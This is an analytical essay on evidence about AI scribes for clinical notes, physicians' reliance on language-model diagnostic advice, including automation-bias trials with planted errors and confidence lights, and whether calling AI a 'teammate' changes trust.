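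The time saved in the Wisconsin trial was about 20 minutes a day. *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout*, in Healthcare Purchasing News, reported 30 minutes, presumably the estimate before Afshar and Baumann removed outliers that their conversion to an eight-hour day had created. Without the outliers, the fall in after-hours work was no longer significant (−0.19 hours, −0.38 to 0.00).

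Both trials used ratings to assess accuracy rather than checking each note against a recording and counting errors. UCLA physicians used a five-point scale to rate how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. The averages were 2.7 for DAX (2.4 to 3.0) and 2.8 for Nabla (2.6 to 3.0), which correspond to "occasionally". Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common inaccuracies, and physicians reported one mild safety event. In Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but a hospital can't determine from this average how many notes contain a dangerous mistake.

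### Why the work feels lighter than the clock suggests

DAX users saved no measurable time, but their task load fell at least as much as that of Nabla users, who did save time. Adler-Milstein and colleagues found the same mismatch when they compared survey answers from 252 UCSF physicians with the record system's logs. Although 86.5% said the scribe had reduced their documentation time, the amount they thought they had saved was not significantly related to the amount in the logs (odds ratio 0.975, 0.94 to 1.01). A physician whose time had not changed had a 31% chance of reporting a significant reduction, compared with 43% for one who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

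In another medical group, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports logged savings of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most clinicians there thought they were saving hours a week outside clinic time, though the survey covered everyone and the logs covered only the heavier users. Burnout did not change significantly.

One explanation is that a physician who writes notes at six in the evening has had to remember details from the whole day's consultations, while the log records only the minutes spent at the keyboard. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest that losing this burden could feel like saving time. Divided attention is another plausible cause, since typing while listening to a patient is tiring. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) reports direct evidence of a change in attention. Trained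 observers in Singapore found that nine clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation with a scribe and 69.6% without one.

Participants in both trials knew whether they had the scribe, and people who have waited for a popular tool may rate their work more kindly once they get it. This could also account for part of the fall in burnout, but probably not for the extra eye contact. Studies without a control group deserve even less weight, because physicians can get faster without new software, as UCLA's control group did by 18 seconds. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports a fall in burnout from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days at six health systems, but without a control group.

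### Where the time went

Rotenstein and colleagues ran the largest study of what clinicians did with the time saved, following 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. Per eight scheduled hours, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (13.7 to 18.3) than predicted from the comparison group, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall (9.1 to 17.7). Some of the time saved seems to have gone into other work on the record, such as answering messages, looking through test results or checking the notes themselves.

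As far as the logs show, little of the time saved went to rest. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes (interval −6.8 to +0.5). Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports a better result at another health system, where after-hours work fell by "up to" 16.6%, but that figure is the top of a range.

Adopters saw only 0.49 more patients a week (0.17 to 0.81), an increase of 1.7%. At UCSF alone the gain was 0.80 a week, according to TechTarget. In emergency departments, Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* reports no gain in hourly productivity. By the test of scale, clinicians are doing the old job slightly faster. The centres that Rotenstein and colleagues studied had not required clinicians to book more patients, and a hospital that did could get a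 different result. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, asked in an interview with Medical Economics whether five saved minutes should become "five more minutes on the hamster wheel".

In Singapore, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, while consultations stayed about the same length. Tan concludes that clinicians gave the effort they saved on documentation to the patient. The evidence is weak because the study had only nine clinicians, but it fits with what ten Wisconsin clinicians said in interviews, that they could focus on the patient.

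Clinicians' tasks have changed more than the number of patients they see. Most used to write their own notes and now edit notes written by a language model. At Wisconsin's health system, 250 clinicians already had remote human scribes writing their notes. The number using scribes has since dropped to 35, saving $4.4 million. The human scribes may have been better at the job. In the emergency study, they saved physicians 3.3 minutes per note, while the software saved 1.6 minutes and produced longer notes.

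### A break-even calculation

A scribe saves time only if writing a note by hand takes longer than everything the clinician does to get a good one from the software. Suppose a physician sees 20 patients a day and needs five minutes to write each note. With a scribe, consent and setting up take half a minute. The draft is 400 words long, which takes two minutes to read at 200 words a minute, and corrections take another minute. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

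| Minutes per patient | Written by hand | Draft read carefully | Draft skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and setting up | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Correcting | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Total for 20 patients | 100 | 70 | 20 |

Reading the drafts carefully saves 30 minutes a day, while skimming them saves 80. If the drafts grow to 700 words, reading each one carefully takes three and a half minutes and no longer saves any time. Physicians who already write quickly have little to gain, and Adler-Milstein and colleagues found that most of the actual savings went to those who had written slowly.

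The risk of skimming a draft depends on how often drafts contain dangerous errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians at the University of California, Davis, assess 356 drafts from their own visits in the summer of 2024. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented statements in 11.5%. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, the physician judged that an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. (Treating the drafts as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 3.4% to 8.2%.) One of these drafts included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it.

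At that rate, the physician with 20 patients gets about one dangerous draft a day. If careful reading catches nine in ten and skimming catches three in ten, then over ten working days one serious error slips past careful reading and seven slip past skimming. Skimming saves 500 minutes over those ten days but lets through six more errors, or one for every 83 minutes saved. If each takes more than 83 minutes to correct, skimming loses time, even without counting the harm to patients. But the physician who skims goes home earlier, and a colleague who finds the wrong diagnosis a year later may have to spend the time correcting it.

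The calculation leaves out errors in notes that people write themselves, and nobody has properly compared the two kinds of note. The drafts are also from 2024, and newer products may do better. Better drafts would reduce the harm from each lapse in the physician's attention but make lapses more likely. Wachter doubts that anyone who has read 49 perfect notes will give full attention to the fiftieth. At the Davis rate, 49 drafts in a row would be free of serious errors about one time in 14. If only one draft in 1,000 had a serious error, this would happen 19 times in 20, and the physician would have the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described in process plants.

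Hospitals cannot easily tell when physicians fail to check their notes. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians left 14.9% of drafts entirely unedited, but those drafts may have needed no edits, since 68% of the drafts assessed had no faults. Wachter would like drafts to highlight in yellow where the system had low confidence in a word or found a conflict. Highlighting could draw attention to a garbled drug name, but not to an omission, which is the most common error.

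### Does the clinician remember and reason less well?

Writing a note can be part of thinking about the patient. Wachter says that while typing he used to remember questions he had not asked, and he suspects that writing takes more active thought than reading a draft. In a review described in Medical Economics, Lucas Seuren and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh mention anecdotes of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or could not remember the patient at the next visit. They also warn that junior clinicians may lose chances to learn to reason. Their account of the risks draws largely on editorials and opinion pieces.

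Writing notes without a language model often took less thought than the objection implies. Before the Wisconsin trial, 85% of participants used templates, and UCSF physicians copied text from earlier notes. A clinician who fills in a template at night may not be reasoning much either. Clinicians could also remember a visit better if they paid more attention during it. Twenty Wisconsin patients described clearer explanations and more open-ended questions, though they were the only ones who took part out of 856 invited.

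Neither NEJM AI trial measured recall or diagnostic reasoning. A fairly simple experiment could test recall by randomly assigning visits to a scribe or to handwritten notes, then asking the clinician a week later, with the record closed, what the patient said. The case for this experiment is strongest for doctors in training, to whom Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of plant operators directly applies. The 37 residents with scribes in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues spent 94 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours (67 to 122), about six times the average saving.

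## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

A physician can check a scribe's draft note against their memory of the visit, but not a language model's diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis is harder to spot. Researchers study what physicians do with a model's advice by giving them vignettes, which are short written cases with a known diagnosis. Each describes the patient's complaint, history, examination and first laboratory results.

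*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from the end of 2023 that later trials copied. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six case vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works and web searches, and the other half had only those usual resources. For each case, the physicians wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their leading diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for each entry and converted the total to a percentage.

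Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

The 92% should be discounted somewhat. The graders gave no points for a blank box, which favours a program that fills in every box over a physician working under a time limit. Someone had also already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a physician's work.

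### Later trials found gains

Most later trials found that access to a model helps physicians. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. The physicians with GPT-4 also took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews the trials. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports better scores with GPT-4o among 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands.

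Three other trials also measured how well the model did alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh's vignettes and scoring with 70 American physicians. They instructed GPT-4 to present its own analysis alongside the physician's and comment on the differences. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* covers 58 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, with GPT-5.

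| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (model goes first), 82% (physician goes first) | 90% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The kidney trial counted a case as right if the correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three, while the other trials scored the whole answer, so the percentages are not comparable between trials. The two largest gains came where physicians scored low without help. In each trial the model alone scored higher than physicians who had its advice, although in the trial by Everett and colleagues the difference could be due to chance.

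Under-reliance explains much of this gap. Bentegeac and colleagues recorded each answer before and after the physician saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases the physician was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the physician accepted the correction in only 85 (48%). Wrong advice turned just one of 69 right answers into a wrong one. Those 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at the start, including those where GPT-5's advice was also right. The figure therefore shows that harm was rare in this trial, but not how often physicians reject wrong advice when they get it.

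Access to a model made no significant difference to physicians' time per case in Goh and colleagues' study, the Pakistani trial or the kidney trial, so these results don't suggest that a model lets one physician handle far more patients.

### Errors planted in half the cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial designed to measure the harm from wrong advice directly. A team led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. If training protects physicians against automation bias, which means following a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, it should have protected this group fairly well.

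Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could read or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each. Half the physicians got the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration in the AEA RCT Registry, sets out a points scheme much like Goh's.

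Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. The errors lowered scores even though the physicians had taken the course, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group.

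The study also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether ChatGPT helps physicians overall. It compares wrong advice with right advice, though physicians could choose to go without advice.

The 73.3% averages three cases with sound advice and three with flawed advice. If physicians did as well on the sound ones as the other group did, their score *x* on the flawed ones follows from

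(84.9 + *x*) ÷ 2 = 73.3, so *x* = 61.7.

Each flawed recommendation therefore lowered the score by about 23 points, or 28 using the adjusted difference. If three in ten physicians never opened the recommendations, the loss among those who did was around 33 points. The same calculation for the leading diagnosis also gives 61.7%, by coincidence, so physicians lost nearly four marks in ten on the most important part of the answer when the advice was flawed, compared with one in ten when it was sound.

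The calculation assumes that the planted errors did not lower scores on the cases with sound advice. A physician who noticed one error might have distrusted good advice afterwards and scored lower on those cases too. The drop on each flawed case would then be less than 23 points.

The average probably combines physicians who caught the error and lost few marks with others who followed it and lost most of them. The standard deviation of the scores was 19.7 points with error-free advice and 30.5 in the group given some flawed advice. If scores on cases with sound advice varied equally in both groups, those on cases with flawed advice must have had a standard deviation of about 35 points, which is very wide on a scale from 0 to 100.

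These figures also give a rough estimate of when flawed advice is worse than none. If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, the average score is 84.9 − 23.2*e*. A physician who would score 75% alone, as the American physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did, gains from the model as long as fewer than 43% of its recommendations are wrong. A stronger physician, who would score 83% alone, does worse with the model once more than about 8% are wrong. The unaided scores come from outside the Pakistani trial, so this is only an illustration.

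### What happens when errors are rare

A hospital would soon stop using a model that was wrong half the time. The researchers used that rate because at an error rate of 2%, 44 physicians with six cases each would have seen about five flawed recommendations in total, too few to measure anything. The simplest way to apply the result to a better model is to multiply the 23.2-point loss by the share of recommendations that are wrong. That gives an average loss of 11.6 points per case at 50%, 2.3 points at 10% and 0.5 points at 2%.

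The multiplication is correct only if physicians catch the same share of errors no matter how often the model makes them. That is doubtful because, as Endsley argued about automation in general, people are less likely to notice the failures of a more reliable system.

Research on other tasks supports this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labeling data for AI systems missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half when only 10% of the items were targets. A literature review in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds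 that users are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. Hospital physicians often work under these conditions in the evening.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have contributed to these errors, but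 the experiment used a single error rate, so it can't show by how much.

The next table shows how the calculations would change if physicians were less vigilant. It is based on the assumption that physicians in the Lahore trial caught half the planted errors and lost no points on those, so each error they missed lowered their score by 46.4 points. The other catch rates are guesses.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Average loss if vigilance stays the same | Assumed share of errors caught | Loss per flawed case | Average loss with lower vigilance |
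|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.6 | 50% | 23.2 | 11.6 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 30% | 32.5 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 10% | 41.8 | 0.8 |

Even under these pessimistic guesses, patients as a group are much better off with the model that errs 2% of the time. Lower vigilance reduces the gain but can't reverse it, because the loss at 2% could never exceed 0.9 points even if physicians caught no errors. Physicians do, however, become a much weaker safeguard. In the last row of the table they stop only one error in ten, which matters if a hospital justifies using a highly accurate model on the grounds that a physician reviews every recommendation.

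### A traffic light for advice

One possible remedy is to tell physicians which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues in Lahore tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians each worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. This second group scored 7.6 points higher than the first (1.4 to 13.9).

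According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three models were 100% confident, and orange otherwise. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 95, 90 and 40 would average 75 and give a red light, while three ratings of 95 would give an orange one. If most sound advice gets orange, physicians may come to ignore orange, much as analysts ignore an alarm that is always on.

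The gain is encouraging, but it came from two aids used together, and the lower end of its interval is only 1.4 points. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can only change how much a physician trusts the model in general. The light can make a physician suspicious of particular cases, which trust calibration requires. A trial that tested the aids separately would show whether the gain came from the light.

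It also matters whether the warnings made physicians reject good advice. The 7.6 points are an average over flawed and sound cases. If scores on the sound cases stayed the same, those on the flawed cases rose by 15.2 points. But if extra caution cost 5 points on each sound case, the gain on the flawed ones must have been 20.2. In the trial, where half the advice was wrong, both versions produce the same average. In a hospital where 10% is wrong, the first version gains 1.5 points per case and the second loses 2.5:

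0.1 × 20.2 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5.

With these numbers, the aid does harm when fewer than about one in five recommendations are wrong. The kidney trial is some reason for worry, because physicians there already rejected more than half of the corrections they needed. The registry entry lists a planned comparison of results by colour of light, and the scores under orange and green lights would show how physicians handled good advice.

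The other weakness is that models can share an error. The three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also given the advice. If each rater independently missed 20% of bad recommendations, all three would miss 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all missed the same ones, the physician would see a reassuring light beside 20% of the bad recommendations.

Planted errors are probably easier for this system to catch than natural ones. The researchers changed the recommendations by hand, so GPT-5.1 was rating text that often contradicted what it would have written. With a natural error, it rates its own mistake. Missing information may also mislead every rater, because they all read the same incomplete case. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that language models remain highly confident when clinical information is missing and fail to decline to answer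 when the evidence is insufficient.

Physicians can make the same errors as a model even without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family physicians and simulated patients. An assistant generated possible diagnoses in every consultation, but displayed them in only some. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 74.6% of consultations when the suggestions were visible and 62.3% when they were hidden. When the assistant was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while those who could not see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. This difference was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the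 assistant. The hidden suggestions are a useful control because they show that much of the apparent deference to the model comes from cases that mislead both it and the physician. A second opinion from the same kind of model gives little protection in such cases.

### Confidence scores, explanations and sources

Displaying a model's uncertainty in finer detail does not necessarily help people answer more accurately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers from a model that was wrong on four. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. Each of the other three saw a different display: a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the words the model had been least likely to choose. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups,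 with no significant difference.

People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often (73.0% versus 67.4%), perhaps because they assumed the unshaded words had been verified. People who saw a score for each step had something to inspect within the answer, and they opened its linked sources less often (on 32% of questions versus 56%) and ran fewer web searches. Robert Wachter's suggestion to highlight doubtful words in draft notes in yellow deserves a similar test before hospitals adopt it. The participants were lay people and the model was small, so physicians using a better model may react differently.

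Evidence conflicts on whether a model's explanations help physicians. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and scans. Some worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were more accurate than those who worked alone, by 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2). Neither the bare diagnosis nor the list improved accuracy significantly.

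Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists tell good advice from bad, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with reasoning, no better than the 25–31% for a bare diagnosis. When GPT-4 gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first entry 63–80% of the time, so the list looks like the dangerous format. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first entry in the list), so the radiologists had better advice to follow. Reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this, but the advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong.

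Another experiment was less favorable to explanations. According to the trade publication DHInsights, text explanations raised participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI's diagnosis was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone. *AI Consilium* cites two more studies with similar findings. In one, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations. In the other, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. These results suggest that an explanation mainly makes advice more persuasive, whether the advice is right or wrong.

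Showing physicians a system's sources should be safer than showing them its explanations, because they can read the sources themselves. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers from a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and displays the passages it used. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

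The effect of the sources depended heavily on whether the physician found them convincing:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the system's answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: took the correction | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians' trust in the system was reasonable. When a majority of those who rated a question found at least one supporting source, the system's answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. A physician who defers because a source seems to support the answer will therefore usually be right. But the remaining wrong answers also come with sources that seem to support them, because a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer.

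The second row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not control which sources seemed convincing, so physicians already persuaded by an answer may have read its source more generously. Since everyone answered twice, some of the improvement may come from thinking again. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle much of this by pairing right and wrong answers with sources that prove the answer, merely share its topic or contradict it. They also suggest that systems should warn when a search found little, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. The second suggestion seems more promising, because physicians would make the check just when they might abandon a right answer.

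### From vignettes to patients

Physicians judging test cases in a trial have only a few to get through, no patients waiting and no consequences for mistakes. In real care they may rely on a model more, because time is short, or less, because a mistake can kill someone. The field evidence is thin and mixed. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes two outpatient clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted a care plan, received a model's feedback and could then revise it. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, so the advice influenced them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found little sign of influence in another trial with real patients. The researchers tried to tell physicians' notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and did little better than chance. They take this as strong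 evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the model's assessments, but it is equally consistent with the physicians having ignored the chatbot.

To measure how often physicians ignore good advice and how often they follow bad advice, a hospital needs to know what they thought before the advice appeared. It could record a provisional diagnosis first, then compare both that diagnosis and the model's advice with what the patient turned out to have. The results would reflect the error rate the hospital really has. Giving a diagnosis first would also keep physicians in practice at diagnosing on their own.

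In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first and then saw the model's analysis scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the analysis first. The advice still improved the scores of those who answered first in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The model's analysis was supposed to be separate from the physician's, but it was less independent when the model had already received the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, it included all three of those diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the physician's first answer out of the text it sends to the model.

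## The same model presented as a tool or as a teammate

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with the same model when they saw its analysis before giving their own answers. An employer can make a smaller change by rewording how the model is introduced. *Teammate or tool?*, an article by Hoffa from Purdue University, reports that Asana and Microsoft already present their AI agents as teammates. The word might be harmless marketing, or it might change how carefully people check the model's output.

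Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, ran an online experiment with 778 participants. Each person worked in real time with a commercial language model on a task in which the person's and the model's contributions depended on each other. The researchers introduced the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate.

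Flathmann and colleagues found that participants who were introduced to the model as a teammate rather than a tool trusted it significantly more and were more positive when they talked with it. They also rated its performance highly and accepted it readily. Participants' earlier experience with AI still predicted how they saw the model.

A statistically significant effect could still be small here. If the two groups were equally large, an experiment of this size had a good chance of detecting a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, typically about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The experiment also cannot show whether the effect would last through six months of daily work, during which an operator sees the model's mistakes and is held responsible for them.

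Everyone used the same model, so the extra trust cannot reflect extra reliability. Whether it helps depends on how much people already trusted the model. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the word "teammate" leads an operator to accept ten more of its answers with no better idea of which are right. Eight of the ten will be right and two wrong, so the change helps if accepting a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. It might help the kidney specialists in the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, who rejected more than half of the corrections they needed. It probably wouldn't help a security analyst, who could leave an intruder in the network by accepting one wrong answer.

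Experiments that only describe an AI system have found weaker effects. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked about 150 people to imagine a working day with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the tool group rated the AI 28 on average and the teammate group rated it 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the AI as more of a teammate reported a stronger feeling of team cohesion, but enthusiasm for AI could explain both answers.

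Calling an AI a "teammate" may also both raise and lower people's intention to use it. In the last of three studies in Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson's *What's in a Name?* (2026), 505 students read about an AI joining their team. Those who read "teammate" thought it had more agency, meaning the ability to plan and pursue goals, and more conscious experience than those who read "tool". The word raised their intention to use the AI by 0.13 points through perceived agency, but lowered it by 0.35 points with perceived agency and experience held constant. The researchers suggest that the word may also make people fear for their jobs.

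### Why conversation suggests a shared purpose

The participants in the 778-person experiment talked with the model, which may be why the label had more effect on them. Between people, a relevant reply is good evidence of understanding, because someone who has not understood can seldom produce one. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes other small signals that partners in a task send each other: they acknowledge a message, repeat what they took it to mean and indicate that they are about to act. The agreement to work together is usually unspoken, so people rely on these signals to tell whether the other party is still taking part.

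A language model can write like a teammate because its training text contains many examples of people working together. If the oven technician types "we need to keep the second oven cooler", the model may answer "Understood, we'll hold it at 200 degrees until the new shift arrives." This reply doesn't imply, as it would from a colleague, that someone cares whether the batch spoils or will keep an eye on the gauge. The model won't monitor the oven unless other software runs it again before the shift changes.

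John Lee and Katrina See anticipated in 2004 that people might attribute intentions to automation once it took on human features such as speech. Several experiments with language models are consistent with this. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text with a voice. With the voice, the system seemed more human to participants and its information seemed more accurate. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, found that professionals reported more positive emotions when they worked with AI, and attributes this to the AI's use of language.

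*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) compared four versions of a robot that gave people different amounts of spoken or written support. Language feedback raised trust and made the robot seem more intelligent, but more support was not always better. As the robot became more active, people also disagreed more about how far to trust it. A designer who adds conversation to build trust may therefore lead some operators to trust the robot too much and others to trust it less.

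People's beliefs about the system's inner life also seem to matter. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the belief that an AI acts independently from the belief that it can feel, and reports that the belief in feeling changed people's reactions more on average. Designers of workplace systems may want operators to know that an agent acts on its own, but they have no reason to suggest that it has feelings. This is awkward because a friendly conversational style can suggest both.

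These experiments are better evidence about trust and warmth than about whether people believe a model shares their goals. The students' higher ratings of agency come closest to showing that belief, but the students had only read a description. A better test would give the model a goal that conflicts with the operator's, such as finishing quickly even if accuracy suffers, and measure how long the operator takes to notice when the model is called a tool and when it is called a teammate.

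### What a machine needs to be a team player

Researchers who favour the idea of machine teammates usually have something more demanding in mind than a friendly tone. Klein and colleagues set out ten challenges. To be a team player, an automated system must

1. enter into a "Basic Compact", an agreement to work together and to repair misunderstandings
2. model its partners' intentions and actions
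3. be predictable, as its partners must be to it
4. accept direction
5. make its own status and intentions obvious
6. interpret its partners' signals about theirs
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes
8. plan together with its partners and adjust how independently it acts
9. help direct attention to what matters
10. keep the effort of coordinating low

They did not expect machines to enter the compact as fully as people do. Two years earlier, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had singled out observability and directability. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for designing robots that work with people, added predictability. These three properties make a practical test because an operator can check each one without deciding whether a machine can agree to anything.

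A partner is observable if the others can see what it is doing and what it will do next. Language models have an advantage over the alarm panel here, because the operator can ask for a report at any moment and get one in plain words. But the report, like a model's explanations of its advice, may not match what the model did, so it is safer to rely on an independent record of the searches and commands the agent ran. The screenshots that Banstola and colleagues added to their security agent served this purpose.

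Predictability, which lets partners rely on each other's next action when planning their own, is the condition that language models meet worst. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, says that a model may answer a question superbly and then make egregious errors when someone rewords it slightly. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) examined the roles that language models play in human decisions and found that the role a designer chooses can also influence the model's outputs and decisions. So if a company writes "you are a member of the team" into the model's instructions as well as its staff newsletter, it may change both the model's advice and how much staff trust it. An experiment that changes only what people are told about the model cannot measure the effect on its advice.

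A partner is directable if others can redirect it smoothly when they see the need. Ordinary language makes this much easier than fixed commands do, since the technician can interrupt with "no, the other oven". But such orders can be ambiguous, and "cooler" might mean five degrees or fifty. The operator must also see the need in time. An agent that completes twenty steps while the operator reads about the third is directable only if it stops before irreversible steps.

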